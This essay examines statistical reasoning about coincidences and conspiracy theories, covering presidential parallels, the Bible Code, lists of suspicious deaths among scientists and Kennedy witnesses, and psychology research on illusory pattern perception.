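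Fishel also showed how to improve a list. "Ronald" has six letters and "Woodrow" has seven, so he used Woodrow Wilson's first name, Thomas, which also has six. The other winner, Arturo Magidin, found sixteen parallels between Kennedy and Álvaro Obregón, a Mexican president shot by an assassin in 1928. Kennedy had three brothers and Obregón had three sisters. Obregón died after his second presidential election but before taking office, and Kennedy died after taking office but before his second election. Counting opposites as matches makes far more parallels possible.

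The organizers had not expected entries about foreign presidents but had never ruled them out. They remarked that amazing coincidences are easier to find when nobody has narrowly defined in advance what to compare. American presidents alone offer plenty of choice, since the 40 men who had held the office by then form 780 pairs. Those who were assassinated form six pairs, as Skeptoid, a podcast about popular myths, points out. Lincoln and Kennedy are also among the presidents historians have written about most, so there are more facts about them to match.

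### The Great Pyramid and the speed of light

The speed of light is 299,792,458 meters per second, and the line of latitude 29.9792458° north crosses the Great Pyramid of Giza. Cook (2026) saw this claim on X and confirmed it in *The Great Pyramid of Giza and the Speed of Light*. He wrote that it must be a coincidence because the meter dates from about four thousand years after the pyramid.

The match is less precise than it looks. Alexander notes that the last three digits add nothing to the match, because the pyramid is much wider than the distances they specify. According to Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, around 20,000 other lines of latitude written to the same precision also cross the pyramid. Without those three digits, the match is six digits long, which Alexander treated as a one-in-a-million chance.

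He then counted how many other matches would have been equally impressive, calling each one a lottery ticket. The number could have appeared in the longitude instead of the latitude (2 options). The speed could have been in meters per second, kilometers per hour, or Egyptian cubits per second or per hour (4). The site could have been the Sphinx (2), the angles could have come from a system with 100 degrees between the equator and the pole (2), and the decimal point or hemisphere could have been different (4). Multiplying these gives 128 tickets. He also allowed for the pyramid's height or width matching instead of its position (3), for Stonehenge (2), and for other physical constants (4), which brought the total to 3,072.

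That reduced the odds from one in a million to about one in 300, which is still impressive. Alexander suspected that the alternatives he had considered were too close to the original claim. A latitude of exactly 30 degrees, for instance, would also have amazed people, because it would put the pyramid a third of the way from the equator to the pole. He did not think aliens had built the pyramid, but he could not fully explain the coincidence.

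Part of the answer may be that Alexander started with the wrong probability. *The Math of Suspicious Coincidences*, a later post replying to his, notes that the pyramid is about 0.2 kilometers wide and the distance from pole to pole is about 20,000 kilometers. If any line crossing the pyramid would have counted, the chance of a match is about 1 in 100,000, not one in a million. With 3,072 tickets, the chance of winning is then about 3 percent. His figure is about right if only a line within about ten meters of the center would have counted, as this one is, but a line near the edge would probably have impressed people too.

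None of these figures is very reliable, because Alexander chose which options to count after seeing the match. He left out the two smaller pyramids at Giza to be fair to the other side. A less careful skeptic could have kept adding options until the match no longer looked surprising, which would be as bad as trying different units until a match appeared.

### Codes in Genesis, War and Peace and Moby-Dick

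In 1994 Doron Witztum, Eliyahu Rips and Yoav Rosenberg published a paper in the journal Statistical Science that seemed to rule out this kind of freedom. They claimed that the Hebrew text of Genesis contains information about rabbis who lived thousands of years after it was written. They looked for words spelled by letters at equal intervals, such as every fiftieth letter. Any long text contains many such words, but they said the names of famous rabbis appeared unusually close to the dates of their births and deaths.

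To test this, they measured how close the names of 32 rabbis were to the rabbis' own dates, then compared the result with a million random shuffles of the dates among the rabbis. They reported that chance would produce such a good result only once in 60,000 times. The editors could not find the error and printed the paper as a "challenging puzzle." According to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics (1999), the editors had not meant to give it scientific approval. Michael Drosnin, a journalist, then reprinted the paper in his bestselling book, *The Bible Code*.

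McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues (1999), in *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle*, found the flexibility in the list of names. Hebrew writers refer to a famous rabbi by names, nicknames and acronyms, often with several spellings, and the 1994 paper used fewer than half of those available. McKay and colleagues made their own list for the same 32 rabbis, keeping 83 of the original names, dropping 20 and adding 29. They argued that each change was no more doubtful than choices in the original. With the new list, the effect in Genesis disappeared, but the rabbis' names and dates were unusually close in a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace*, with odds of one in a million of this happening by chance.

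Small choices could matter this much because a few names dominated the result. Without the four rabbis who contributed most, the odds in Genesis went from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 30. The way of writing dates mattered too. McKay and colleagues identified eight regular forms, which allow 255 combinations. The 1994 paper's combination ranked first on two of their four measures, and third and sixth on the others.

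McKay and colleagues called this "tuning" and declined to speculate about how it had happened. Shlomo Havlin, the scholar credited with the list of names, certified that he had prepared it on his own, but admitted making some mistakes and relying on his scholarly intuition. Witztum replied that the original list followed rules and that the *War and Peace* list broke them, but most of these rules first appeared in a letter Havlin wrote nine or ten years after the lists.

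The *War and Peace* experiment showed that tuning could produce such a result, but not that it had done so in Genesis. Better evidence for that comes from repeating the Genesis experiment with less freedom to tune. McKay and colleagues asked Simcha Emanuel, a historian of the rabbis, to prepare names for the same 32 people without looking at the original list. Chance would produce a result as good as his about 23 percent of the time. They also had him follow the practices of the original authors' earlier list, and got 25 percent. After they pointed out some differences in style and he revised the names, the figure fell to 6.6 percent, still far from 1 in 60,000. If there had been a real code in Genesis, a competent historian's list should have revealed it.

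Drosnin's method had no such test. He searched the text for names and events, then looked for related words nearby. In 1997 he told Newsweek that he would believe his critics if they could find a message about a prime minister's assassination in *Moby-Dick*. McKay (1997) responded in *Assassinations Foretold in Moby Dick!* with examples for Indira Gandhi and Yitzhak Rabin, along with Leon Trotsky, Martin Luther King, Lincoln and Kennedy. McKay's list of where to find the names, *Moby Dick Assassination details*, also gives a location for "M Drosnin." According to the list, the letters of "I Gandhi" are 102,857 apart, and those of "Rabin" are four apart, running backward.

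McKay later searched around the novel's only mention of Afghanistan. In *Moby Dick predicted the "War on Terrorism"*, he reported finding "World," "Trade," "Center," "Osama" and "Atta," the name of the chief September 11 hijacker. He noted that such patterns are harder to find in English than in Hebrew, which has shorter words and more flexible spelling. Some readers had taken his earlier page as a claim that the novel predicted assassinations, so he added a note assuring them that the patterns were pure chance.

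In a search like this, a starting letter and an interval determine a sequence, so the number of sequences grows with the square of the text's length, just as the number of pairs does. *Moby-Dick* has more than 900,000 letters, which gives over 130 billion places where a seven-letter name could appear, counting both directions. At ordinary English letter frequencies, we should expect "Kennedy" to appear about sixty times.

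### Estimating N and p

Nobody knows how many details the Kennedy record contains (N) or how often an innocent detail looks odd (p), whereas the letters in *Moby-Dick* can be counted. Without estimates of both, saying that anything can happen in a large sample explains nothing about a particular record. With 10,000 details, a p of 1 in 100 gives a hundred anomalies and a p of 1 in 10,000 gives one. Someone defending an official account could pick whichever p gives the number of anomalies critics have found, which would be another case of choosing the test after seeing the data.

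A popular rule called Littlewood's law shows how easily this can happen. It holds that a person experiences a one-in-a-million event about once a month. In *Origin of ‘Littlewood’s Law of Miracles’*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern could not find the law in the book people attribute it to, by the mathematician John Littlewood. It seems to have come from the physicist Freeman Dyson, who in 2004 assumed that people see or hear about one event per second for eight hours a day, or about a million a month. But it is unclear what counts as a single event, and someone who counted ten per second would expect a one-in-a-million event every few days.

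Oliver Stone's argument from about 140 weird details has a similar gap. If the Kennedy record contains a million details, 140 is about one in 7,000, and it would not be surprising if innocent details looked odd that often. If they look odd much less often, 140 would be too many for chance. Stone gave no reason to think they look odd so rarely, and the size of the record alone doesn't show how often they do.

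Real details are not independent, either, so anomalies can come in bunches, although their expected number is still Np. Imagine that 10,000 details fall into 100 groups of 100, and that all the details in a group look odd or none do. If each group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of looking odd, the expected number of anomalies is still ten. But about 90 percent of such records would contain no anomalies at all, and most of the rest would contain exactly 100. A single unreliable witness or misfiled box can make many details look odd at once. After Kessinger's apparent mistake in Oklahoma City, for example, many other witnesses reported seeing John Doe 2.

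A cluster of anomalies is therefore weaker evidence against chance than the same number of unrelated ones. A real plot could also produce a cluster, since people hiding one thing may have to hide several others. The number of anomalies can't distinguish a plot from chance, so an investigator has to trace them to their sources and find out whether they share one. For clusters of deaths, the investigator also has to choose the right reference class.

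Researchers can sometimes estimate p from the record of a similar event where nothing happened. Kennedy also rode through crowds in San Antonio and Houston the day before he died. Researchers could mix photographs of those crowds with photographs from Dallas, remove anything that identified the city, and ask people who knew nothing about the case to mark every bystander who looked odd. If they marked no more people in Dallas than in San Antonio, the number of odd bystanders in Dallas would need no special explanation. One of those bystanders might still matter, depending on the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable his behavior would be with and without a plot.

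## Lists of suspicious deaths and how to count them

Governments record how many people die and from what causes, whereas nobody records how often innocent bystanders look odd. If someone presents a series of deaths as evidence of a plot, we can therefore compare it with a base rate, the number of such deaths we would expect if there were no plot. The comparison requires a reference class, the population whose deaths we count, but people who compile lists of suspicious deaths rarely choose one.

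A list usually starts with one or two cases that attract attention. People then search for others and decide who belongs as they find them. A rule that starts as "people who knew military secrets" may be loosened to include an astronomer, and the starting date moves back whenever someone finds an earlier case. A list can keep growing this way for decades. According to Talking Points Memo's *What's Really Underpinning the 'Missing Scientists' Conspiracy Theory*, a list of people whom Bill and Hillary Clinton had supposedly killed had two dozen names in 1993, and some versions now have hundreds.

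### The missing scientists

William Neil McCasland, a retired Air Force major general, disappeared from his home in Albuquerque, New Mexico, on February 27, 2026. He was 68 and had once commanded the Air Force Research Laboratory. According to a House Oversight Committee (2026) letter to the FBI, he took a revolver but left his phone and glasses behind. He had had some contact with UFO enthusiasts, and people online suspected that someone had abducted him for what he knew. His wife replied that the contact had been brief and that any secrets he still had were "very dated," since he had retired almost 13 years earlier.

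People soon connected him with Monica Reza, a materials engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, who had vanished on a hike in June 2025. More names followed. *Mysterious NASA Deaths! (Or Maybe Not...)*, by the life actuary Mary Pat Campbell, quotes a New York Post story of April 9 that listed nine. On April 15 a Fox News reporter asked the White House about ten. By the end of the month, PolitiFact's *Fact-checking claims about missing, dead scientists* (Tuquero 2026) had found 14 in social media posts.

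Several people on the list were not scientists. Melissa Casias was an administrative assistant at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where Anthony Chavez had been a construction foreman. Steven Garcia looked after government property for a plant that makes nonnuclear parts for nuclear weapons. Jason Thomas was a scientist, but he worked on cancer drugs. One widely shared post said nearly everyone on the list had worked together, but Tuquero found no evidence of that.

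The time window was just as loose. Some posts put all the cases within the past 12 months and others within two years. The Fox News reporter said "since mid-2024," although the ten names included Michael Hicks, a planetary scientist who died in July 2023. Gioino (2026), in Fortune, went back to 2022, and the longest lists went back to July 2021, when the physicist Ning Li died in her late seventies.

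The causes of death varied too. A former classmate from Portugal shot and killed Nuno Loureiro, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, two days after killing two students at Brown University. The gunman later killed himself. Someone shot the astronomer Carl Grillmair at his home, and police arrested a man who they believe did not know him. Thomas drowned, and the authorities did not suspect foul play. Five of the ten people had disappeared. News stories emphasized that Hicks's cause of death was undisclosed, and Tuquero also listed it as not public. But *The UAP “Body Count” Doesn’t Add Up*, by the science writer Mick West, reports that the Los Angeles County coroner had recorded heart disease. ("UAP" is the government's term for a UFO.) It is normal for an obituary to omit the cause of death, and the omission seems mysterious only once the person's name is on a list.

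Investigators have identified a killer in one of the two homicides and a suspect in the other, and nobody has connected the two men. This is better evidence against a plot than the variety of methods, since a single organization could vary its methods.

### What the government found

President Trump said on April 16 that he hoped the cases were random and that "we're going to know in the next week and a half," according to Fortune (2026). Four days later, the House committee demanded information from four agencies and, in its letter to the FBI, raised a "possible sinister connection." Committee chairman James Comer saw a "high possibility" of something sinister, according to Skeptic's *The Mystery of Missing and Dead Scientists, Explained* (2026). FBI director Kash Patel told Fox News in late April that the bureau was reviewing the state investigations at the White House's request and would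 produce a report "in short order."

The FBI and federal prosecutors announced on April 29 that Loureiro's killer had acted alone. As for whether the cases were linked, IBTimes UK's *FBI Says No Proof of Link* reported that the bureau had found no evidence of organized wrongdoing but was still investigating. IBTimes UK's *Missing Scientists Deadline Passes With No FBI Answers* reported that the House deadline had passed without any public account of what the FBI had told Congress. By then the list had grown to 13 names.

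The promised report does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. The Democrat Robert Garcia will probably become the committee's chairman in January, according to CBS News' *Top Oversight Democrat sends letters to 12 people close to Trump* (2026), and he could drop the inquiry or continue it. People who believe the theory can cite these inquiries as a sign that officials took it seriously. Officials did take it seriously, but they were mostly responding to the same list.

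### How many deaths to expect

West estimates that about 700,000 Americans hold top secret clearances in aerospace and nuclear work. He would expect about 4,000 of them to die over 22 months, including about 70 by homicide and 180 by suicide. The list of suspicious cases had ten people on it, counting disappearances and deaths from any cause.

We can work out the rates he used. Following 700,000 people for 22 months gives about 1.28 million person-years, so 70 homicides is a rate of 5.5 per 100,000 people a year, and 180 suicides is a rate of 14. Both are close to the national rates. His 4,000 deaths give a rate of about 310, roughly a third of the national rate, which makes sense because most very old people no longer work.

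People with clearances have jobs and have passed background checks, so they are probably less likely than other Americans to die by homicide, and perhaps by suicide. Even if West's rates are double the true ones, we would still expect 125 violent deaths. He also leaves out retired workers, although McCasland, Chavez and Grillmair had all retired. The population he should count is everyone whose death could have put them on the list. Since the list included a cancer researcher, that population must be much larger than 700,000.

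The table applies West's rates to other reference classes and windows.

| Reference class | Window | All deaths | Homicides and suicides | Homicides only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700,000 cleared workers | 22 months | 4,000 | 250 | 70 |
| 700,000 cleared workers | 57 months, back to Li's death | 10,400 | 650 | 180 |
| 150,000 cleared workers in Los Angeles, New Mexico and Boston | 22 months | 860 | 54 | 15 |
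| 60,000 people at NASA and related employers | 3 years | 560 | 35 | 10 |
| 2 million American researchers | 4 years | 25,000 | 1,600 | 440 |
| One workplace of 6,000 people | 1 year | 19 | 1 | 0.3 |

In The NESS (2026), Steven Novella gave the figure of 2 million researchers and wrote that 73,000 of them would die in four years. He used the death rate for the whole population, including the very old, so 25,000 is a better estimate for people of working age, though the lower number doesn't affect his argument.

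A narrow enough class does change the answer. Two homicides in one year at a workplace of 6,000 people would be unusual, since the chance is about 4 percent. But among a hundred such workplaces, about four would have a year like that, and someone looking for a cluster would find them.

West gives no expected number of disappearances, although half of the ten people had disappeared. Campbell used Gemini, Google's AI model, to estimate that a few people would go missing in three years from a workforce of about 60,000. She also points out that Western states with a lot of empty land have high rates of missing persons, and that many people at these laboratories like to hike. Reza, Chavez and Casias had all worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory or Los Alamos, so the list is roughly in line with her estimate. However, the estimate is loose, and it is the weakest part of the statistical case against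 the theory.

West also noted that all ten cases were in or around Los Angeles, New Mexico and Boston, where many cleared workers live, and that none were in Huntsville, Alabama, another aerospace center. The longer lists have a fourth cluster in Huntsville, with three people: Li; Amy Eskridge, who also worked on antigravity; and the NASA engineer Joshua LeBlanc.

### The Kennedy witnesses

On February 26, 1967, the London Sunday Times reported an actuary's calculation that the odds against so many deaths among witnesses to the Kennedy assassination were 100,000 trillion to one. In 1973 a tabloid published to accompany the film *Executive Action* repeated the figure, now applied to 18 witnesses.

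In April 1978, G. Robert Blakey, chief counsel of the House committee that found the Umbrella Man, asked the newspaper for the study (Blakey 1978). The newspaper's legal manager, Antony Whitaker, replied that the story was "based on a careless journalistic mistake" and that later editions that day had corrected it. The first edition had already gone to the United States. The committee printed the letters in volume 4 of its hearings.

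Whitaker explained that the actuary had answered correctly, but "we asked him the wrong question." The paper had asked about the chance that 15 named people out of the whole American population would die within a short period. It should have asked about the chance that any 15 people in the Warren Commission's index would die.

Just under 1 percent of Americans died each year in the mid-1960s, so a typical person had roughly a 3 percent chance of dying between the assassination and the article. The chance that 15 particular people would all die is then 0.03 to the 15th power, or about 1 in 10^23. This matches the paper's figure of 100,000 trillion if the paper meant the old British trillion, which has 18 zeros. But about 17 of the 552 witnesses who gave testimony would be expected to have died by then, and the index also named people who never testified.

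Of the 18 deaths on the film's list, 13 were violent. Accidents, suicides and homicides would normally have killed only one or two of 552 people in that time. The difference would have been startling if all 13 had testified, but the people who compiled these lists also included deaths of people who were not witnesses.

The House committee asked the Congressional Research Service to look into 21 of the deaths. *Analysis of Reports and Data Bearing on Circumstances of Death* (Neale, 1978) was based on newspapers and books, with no field investigation. Neale found that Edward Benavides was on the list because of a theory that the killers had mistaken him for his look-alike brother, who had seen the murder of a Dallas policeman on the day of the assassination. David Goldstein had helped the FBI trace a revolver, but even the critic who listed him said he had died of natural causes. Hale Boggs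 had served on the Warren Commission, but he disappeared almost nine years after the assassination, on a small plane over Alaska in bad weather.

Lee Bowers, a witness to the Kennedy assassination, saw some kind of commotion near the grassy knoll, a slope beside the motorcade's route. He died in 1966 when his car hit a bridge abutment. Penn Jones, a Texas newspaper editor who compiled the best-known list of suspicious deaths, reported that a doctor had noticed a "strange shock" in Bowers. The doctor told another writer that Bowers's heavy sweating had made him wonder about a heart attack, but that he would expect shock after such a crash.

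Neale did not dismiss every case, and he thought the committee might look further into the death of Bill Hunter, a reporter whom an off-duty policeman had shot inside a public safety building in California, apparently by accident. The committee decided that it could not do a valid actuarial study because the lists included too many different kinds of people. No one could calculate the right odds for lists with such loose criteria, which also made it easy to add names.

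### What a real excess would look like

A fair test would set the group, the time period and the causes of death to be counted before anyone looked at the deaths. Someone with personnel and pension records could then count every death among people who had access to a secret program and compare the rate with that of similar workers who did not. Hospital staff reclassified deaths after they began to suspect the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk, and a fair test would have to avoid doing the same. Campbell says actuaries usually want a few hundred deaths before they trust a rate. Her group of 60,000 would have that many in three years, but nine names picked from news stories are too few.

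Even a good test could miss a real plot. Suppose someone had murdered ten of West's 700,000 workers. The expected number of homicides would rise from 70 to 80, but the actual number typically varies by about eight from chance alone, so the total would not reveal the murders. If the killers had disguised them as heart attacks, ten more deaths among 4,000 would not stand out either. West concludes that the pattern is not real, and he is probably right, but the base rates show only that the number of deaths needs no special explanation. His case also rests on what he found out about the individual deaths.

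Mortality statistics are also little help in judging any one death. In 2006 someone poisoned Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian intelligence officer, with radioactive polonium in London. One death would not have stood out in Britain's mortality statistics, but polonium poisoning is so rare that a single case was enough to start a murder investigation. An unusual cause of death, a suspect or a threat can justify suspicion about a single death without a list of others.

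Relatives often know about a person's health and state of mind, but they may know little about a classified job. Hicks's daughter said he had known medical problems, and Grillmair's widow called the theory "absolute nonsense." Relatives of Melissa Casias first said she had probably chosen to leave. After the New Mexico State Police (2026) announced on May 30 that they had identified her remains, her family said they would "continue to pursue answers for justice," according to the Miami Herald (2026). They also said searchers had already covered the area where she was found. It would be wrong to count these later statements as support for a plot against scientists, or to use the earlier one to dismiss the family's questions. As of June 1, the state's medical investigator had not determined how she died.

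## How people see patterns in random material, and how strongly this predicts conspiracy belief

The list of missing scientists that West examined has ten deaths and disappearances in 22 months, an average of roughly one every two months. If they fell at random, there would be a 91 percent chance of at least two in the same month, and on average about fourteen of the 22 months would have none. Someone reading the dates would see quiet stretches and bursts, and might wonder what had happened in the busy months.

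Psychologists call it illusory pattern perception when someone reports a pattern in randomly generated material. It is the form of apophenia they can measure in experiments, because they know the material is random. People often cite it as a cause of conspiracy theories, which could mean either that nearly everyone sees patterns in noise or that people who believe conspiracy theories see more of them than others do. Most of the experiments test only the second possibility.

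### Why random sequences look patterned

Each toss of a fair coin has an even chance of matching the one before it. In ten tosses, the chance of getting the same side at least four times in a row is 46 percent. In a hundred tosses, the chance of a streak of six or more is about 80 percent. People tend to expect random sequences to alternate more than they do, so ordinary ones look too streaky to them.

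van Prooijen, Douglas and De Inocencio (2017), in *Connecting the dots*, ran into this problem while preparing an experiment. They had a website generate a hundred coin tosses, requiring only that half be heads, and cut the result into ten sets of ten. The first set came out as HTHHHHHHTH, which has six heads in a row and reads the same backward. Any set of ten has a 1 in 32 chance of being symmetrical, so the chance of at least one such set among ten is about 27 percent. Someone who saw only that set could reasonably have suspected that a person had designed it.

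It is sometimes reasonable to suspect that a coin is rigged after a long streak. Any particular sequence of ten tosses has the same probability with a fair coin, 1 in 1,024, but a rigged coin produces long streaks more often, though ten tosses are rarely enough to tell the two coins apart.

### Coin tosses, paintings and belief

van Prooijen and colleagues ran five online studies with American participants. In the first, 264 people rated each set of tosses from "completely random" to "completely determined," then rated the whole sequence of a hundred. They also said how far they believed nine existing conspiracy theories, such as that the government knew about the September 11 attacks in advance. A further set of questions concerned a conspiracy that the researchers had adapted from earlier work, in which the makers of the energy drink Red Bull put illegal substances in it and pay off food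 inspectors. Since the Red Bull theory was fictitious, nobody could have picked it up from friends or the internet.

People who saw more pattern in the tosses also tended to believe more in both the existing theories and the Red Bull theory. The correlations were .37 and .44, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means the scores do not rise or fall together. If scores on both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of .37 means that of every 100 people in the half who saw more pattern, 62 would also be in the half who believed more, compared with 50 if there were no link. That is a substantial relationship for this kind of research, but there are many exceptions.

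In the second study, the researchers tried to change how much pattern people saw in coin tosses. Participants guessed the next toss after each set. The researchers told half of them to look for a pattern and use their intuition, and told the others that the sequences were random and that every toss had a 50 percent chance of being heads. The people looking for patterns rated the tosses as more patterned, 4.03 compared with 3.32 on a seven-point scale, but they did not believe conspiracy theories any more than the others.

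van Prooijen and colleagues nevertheless reported an "indirect effect" of the instruction on belief. They got this by combining two links: the instruction raised perceived patterns, and people who perceived more patterns believed more theories. The instruction was assigned at random, so the first link is causal. The second is only a correlation (.23 with existing theories), and something else about these people could explain it. The researchers acknowledged that without a direct effect they could not draw conclusions about cause.

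The study did not find a direct effect, but that is not strong evidence against a causal link. Even if the whole correlation were causal, a rise of 0.71 points in perceived patterns should raise belief by only about 0.07 points on a five-point scale. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 3,000 people, and the study had 223.

In the third study, 214 people looked at nine paintings, either regular geometric designs by Victor Vasarely or tangled drip paintings by Jackson Pollock. Nearly everyone saw patterns in the Vasarelys, and seeing them was uncorrelated with belief in existing conspiracy theories (.00). For the Pollocks, the correlation was .36. This is the most informative of the five studies because it suggests that believers notice more patterns than other people mainly when most viewers see little or no pattern.

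Jackson Pollock chose where to put the paint, so his paintings are not random in the way a coin toss is. Van Prooijen and colleagues acknowledged that art specialists might dispute the word "random", but argued that what mattered was how the paintings looked to the participants.

Careless answers may also account for some of the result. Participants earned 75 cents for 15 to 20 minutes, and some people in online studies click without reading. Someone who marked the middle of every scale would appear to see too much pattern in Pollock, see too little in Vasarely, and hold more supernatural beliefs than average. Supernatural belief did correlate at .32 with seeing patterns in Pollock and at −.31 with seeing them in Vasarely. Carelessness explains the conspiracy results less well, because the average belief in existing theories was close to the middle of the scale. People who said they knew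 the paintings also believed more conspiracy theories (.38), though few people said they did. The researchers wondered whether believers overestimate their knowledge, but people who give high ratings to everything would produce the same correlation.

The fourth study reversed the order. About 400 people read a blog post by a supposed believer in the paranormal, a conspiracy theorist or a skeptic, then judged the coin tosses and the Pollocks. They also rated statements such as "Many things that happen in the world are no coincidence." Which post people read made little difference. Readers of the conspiracy post gave the coin tosses an average of 2.74 out of 7, and readers of the skeptical post gave them 2.48. How much people agreed with the post mattered more. Agreement with the conspiracy theorist correlated at .48 with seeing patterns in the tosses. Its correlation with seeing patterns in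 the paintings was only .16, which could have been due to chance. People who agreed with the skeptic saw slightly less pattern in the tosses.

In the fifth study, 228 people read an article that either encouraged or discouraged suspicion about government surveillance and September 11. Those who read the suspicious version agreed more that world events are connected, 4.73 versus 4.36 on a seven-point scale. They also believed somewhat more in unrelated theories, such as ones about the moon landing and HIV, but no more in the Red Bull theory. This suggests that one conspiracy theory can make others more credible. The study is weak evidence about seeing patterns in noise, because participants weren't shown random material. Believing that world events are no coincidence is also close to believing in conspiracies, an overlap the researchers discussed.

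### Studies that found a weaker link or none

Two years before these results appeared, *Nothing Happens by Accident, or Does It* (Dieguez, Wagner-Egger and Gauvrit, 2015) reported three studies that looked for the same link and did not find it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Coincidence or Conspiracy*, 107 university students in the first study saw 40 strings of twelve Xs and Os. The researchers told them that some strings came from a fair coin and others from something nonrandom, such as a team's wins and losses. The students rated how random each string was, then answered questions about conspiracy theories in what they thought was a separate task. The other two studies, with 123 students and 217 adults online, also found no link.

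Believers and nonbelievers judged the strings alike, and both judged them well. For example, they rated XXXXXXXXXOOX as less random than XOOXOXOOOOXX. A fair coin is equally likely to produce either string, but a short computer program is more likely to produce the first, so it is sensible to suspect that something other than a coin made it. Dieguez and colleagues found no association between conspiracy belief and judgments of randomness, even when they explicitly offered malevolent human intervention as the alternative to chance.

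van Prooijen and colleagues offered two explanations for the disagreement. The earlier researchers had picked their strings to vary in complexity, and included some that a coin would almost never produce, such as the same letter twelve times. People who recognize randomness well may also recognize its absence well, so a single score for both could hide a difference between believers and others. This is plausible, but they called it speculation. They also pointed out that at least two of the three samples were students, and that earlier research had linked errors about probability to paranormal belief in the general population but not at universities.

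The second explanation has not held up well, although one study did find a link among students. Hartmann and Müller (2023), in *Illusory perception of visual patterns in pure noise*, showed 278 undergraduates ten pictures filled with visual static, six of which contained no object. Students more inclined to report an object in those six also believed more conspiracy theories about COVID-19, with a correlation of .21.

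Sternisko, Delouvée and Van Bavel (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between randomness dismissal and conspiracist ideation*, tested whether education, culture or sample size explained why earlier results had conflicted. In a preregistered repeat of an influential earlier study, with 521 Americans and 293 people in Switzerland, they found correlations between .03 and .15 between dismissing chance and conspiracy belief. None of the three factors fully explained the conflict, although culture made an unexpected difference. They then combined 55 results from the literature and got an average correlation of .16. This is the best single estimate of how strongly dismissing chance predicts conspiracy belief, and it is less than half the figure from the first coin-toss study.

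Salim (2025), in *Replication of Study 2 by van Prooijen et al*, repeated the second coin-toss study with 227 Americans as a class project at Stanford. Telling people to look for patterns again raised the amount they saw, from 3.16 to 4.15, a bigger effect than in the original. As in the original, the instruction did not raise belief in conspiracy theories. Perceived patterns correlated at only .07 with belief in existing theories, which could easily be chance, and at .16 with belief in the Red Bull theory.

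A single class project is weak evidence. The plausible range for its lower correlation is −.06 to .20, which fits the average of .16 that Sternisko and colleagues found better than it fits the original .23.

| Source | People | Correlation with conspiracy belief | Of 100 people in the more pattern-prone half, number in the more believing half |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Prooijen and colleagues, first study, coin tosses | 264 | .37 | 62 |
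| van Prooijen and colleagues, second study, coin tosses | 223 | .23 | 57 |
| Hartmann and Müller, snowy pictures | 278 | .21 | 57 |
| Salim, coin tosses | 227 | .07 | 52 |
| Sternisko and colleagues, replication | 814 | .03 to .15 | 51 to 55 |
| Sternisko and colleagues, average of 55 results | many studies | .16 | 55 |

The coin-toss rows use belief in existing theories, and the last column assumes bell-shaped scores.

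### Faces and houses in visual noise

A person who often reports objects in snowy pictures may have poor eyesight for such pictures, or may just be quick to say yes. Signal detection theory, a standard method for studying perception, can separate these. It requires some pictures that contain a target and some that do not. Saying yes to a target is a hit, and saying yes to pure noise is a false alarm. The method converts each rate to a Z score, its position on a bell curve, and calculates two quantities:

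- Sensitivity, or d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate), is how well someone distinguishes targets from noise.
- Response bias, or c = −[Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)] / 2, is how ready someone is to say yes. Negative values mean a greater readiness.

Suppose one person says yes to 80 percent of the targets and 20 percent of the noise pictures, while another says yes to 90 percent and 34 percent. Both have a sensitivity of about 1.7, so they are equally good at telling targets from noise. The second person is more inclined to say yes, with a bias of about −0.43 compared with 0 for the first.

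Müller and Hartmann (2023) used this method in *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception*. Psychology students recruited the 723 participants from among their friends and relatives. Half the participants looked for faces and half for houses. In the first hundred pictures, half contained a target. In the next hundred, either a quarter or three quarters did, and the researchers told participants which to expect.

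People with stronger paranormal beliefs more often reported targets that weren't there, were worse at telling targets from noise and were more inclined to say yes. They missed neither more nor fewer targets than people with weaker beliefs. If they had simply said yes more often to everything, they would have missed fewer. Carelessness is also an unlikely explanation, because it would have made them miss more.

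The results for conspiracy belief were less clear. Müller and Hartmann measured a general conspiracy outlook and belief in theories about COVID-19. Neither predicted false alarms overall. Both did when three quarters of the pictures contained a target, but not when half or a quarter did. The researchers suggested that people with a conspiracy outlook might be more influenced by having just seen many real targets. If this holds up, someone who has just read about several real conspiracies may be readier to see another. But the researchers had not registered the study in advance, and they tested many combinations of beliefs and conditions. The result also fits poorly with their own snowy pictures, most of which contained no object, because conspiracy belief still predicted seeing one there.

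The expectations created by the task affected false alarms much more than paranormal belief did. When the share of pictures containing a face rose from a quarter to three quarters, the false alarm rate rose from 15 to 26 percent. Someone one standard deviation above average in paranormal belief, which is roughly the top sixth, had about 10 percent higher odds of a false alarm, enough to raise a rate of 22 percent to just under 24 percent. Readers who open an investigation's files expecting to find suspicious details are in a similar position to the participants who expected a face in three pictures out of four.

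### Whether losing control makes people see patterns

Even if believers and others differ only slightly in how they perceive noise, circumstances might still push people toward seeing both patterns and conspiracies. Whitson and Galinsky (2008) made a well-known case for this in *Lacking control increases illusory pattern perception*. In six experiments, people who lacked control were more likely to see images in noise, find false correlations in stock market information, perceive conspiracies and develop superstitions. Letting them affirm their sense of self weakened the effect. Whitson and Galinsky argued that all of these responses came from a need for structure.

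Assassinations and terrorist attacks do make people feel powerless, but van Elk and Lodder (2018), in *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception*, ran seven experiments and found no effect of people's sense of control on such perception. Three experiments measured magical thinking, one conspiracy belief, one paranormal belief, and two the tendency to detect other agents. Their statistical analysis favored the absence of an effect over its presence. They also reanalyzed an earlier review of such experiments and found strong signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results had been more likely to be published.

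These results count heavily against the laboratory version of the claim, though only one of the seven experiments concerned conspiracy theories. van Elk and Lodder particularly doubted a common technique in which researchers try to change how much control participants feel by asking them to recall an episode from their own lives. Recalling a minor setback may barely change a person's sense of control. Such experiments cannot rule out that losing a job or living through a war makes people more suspicious.

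A related idea, that people turn to conspiracy theories when their sense of meaning is disturbed, has also been hard to confirm. *Experimental manipulation of uncanny feeling does not increase adherence to conspiracy theories* reports five studies, with 1,041 people in total, that used absurdist art and literature to make participants feel that something was off. A sixth study, with 266 people, used personal memories. Conspiracy belief did not robustly increase.

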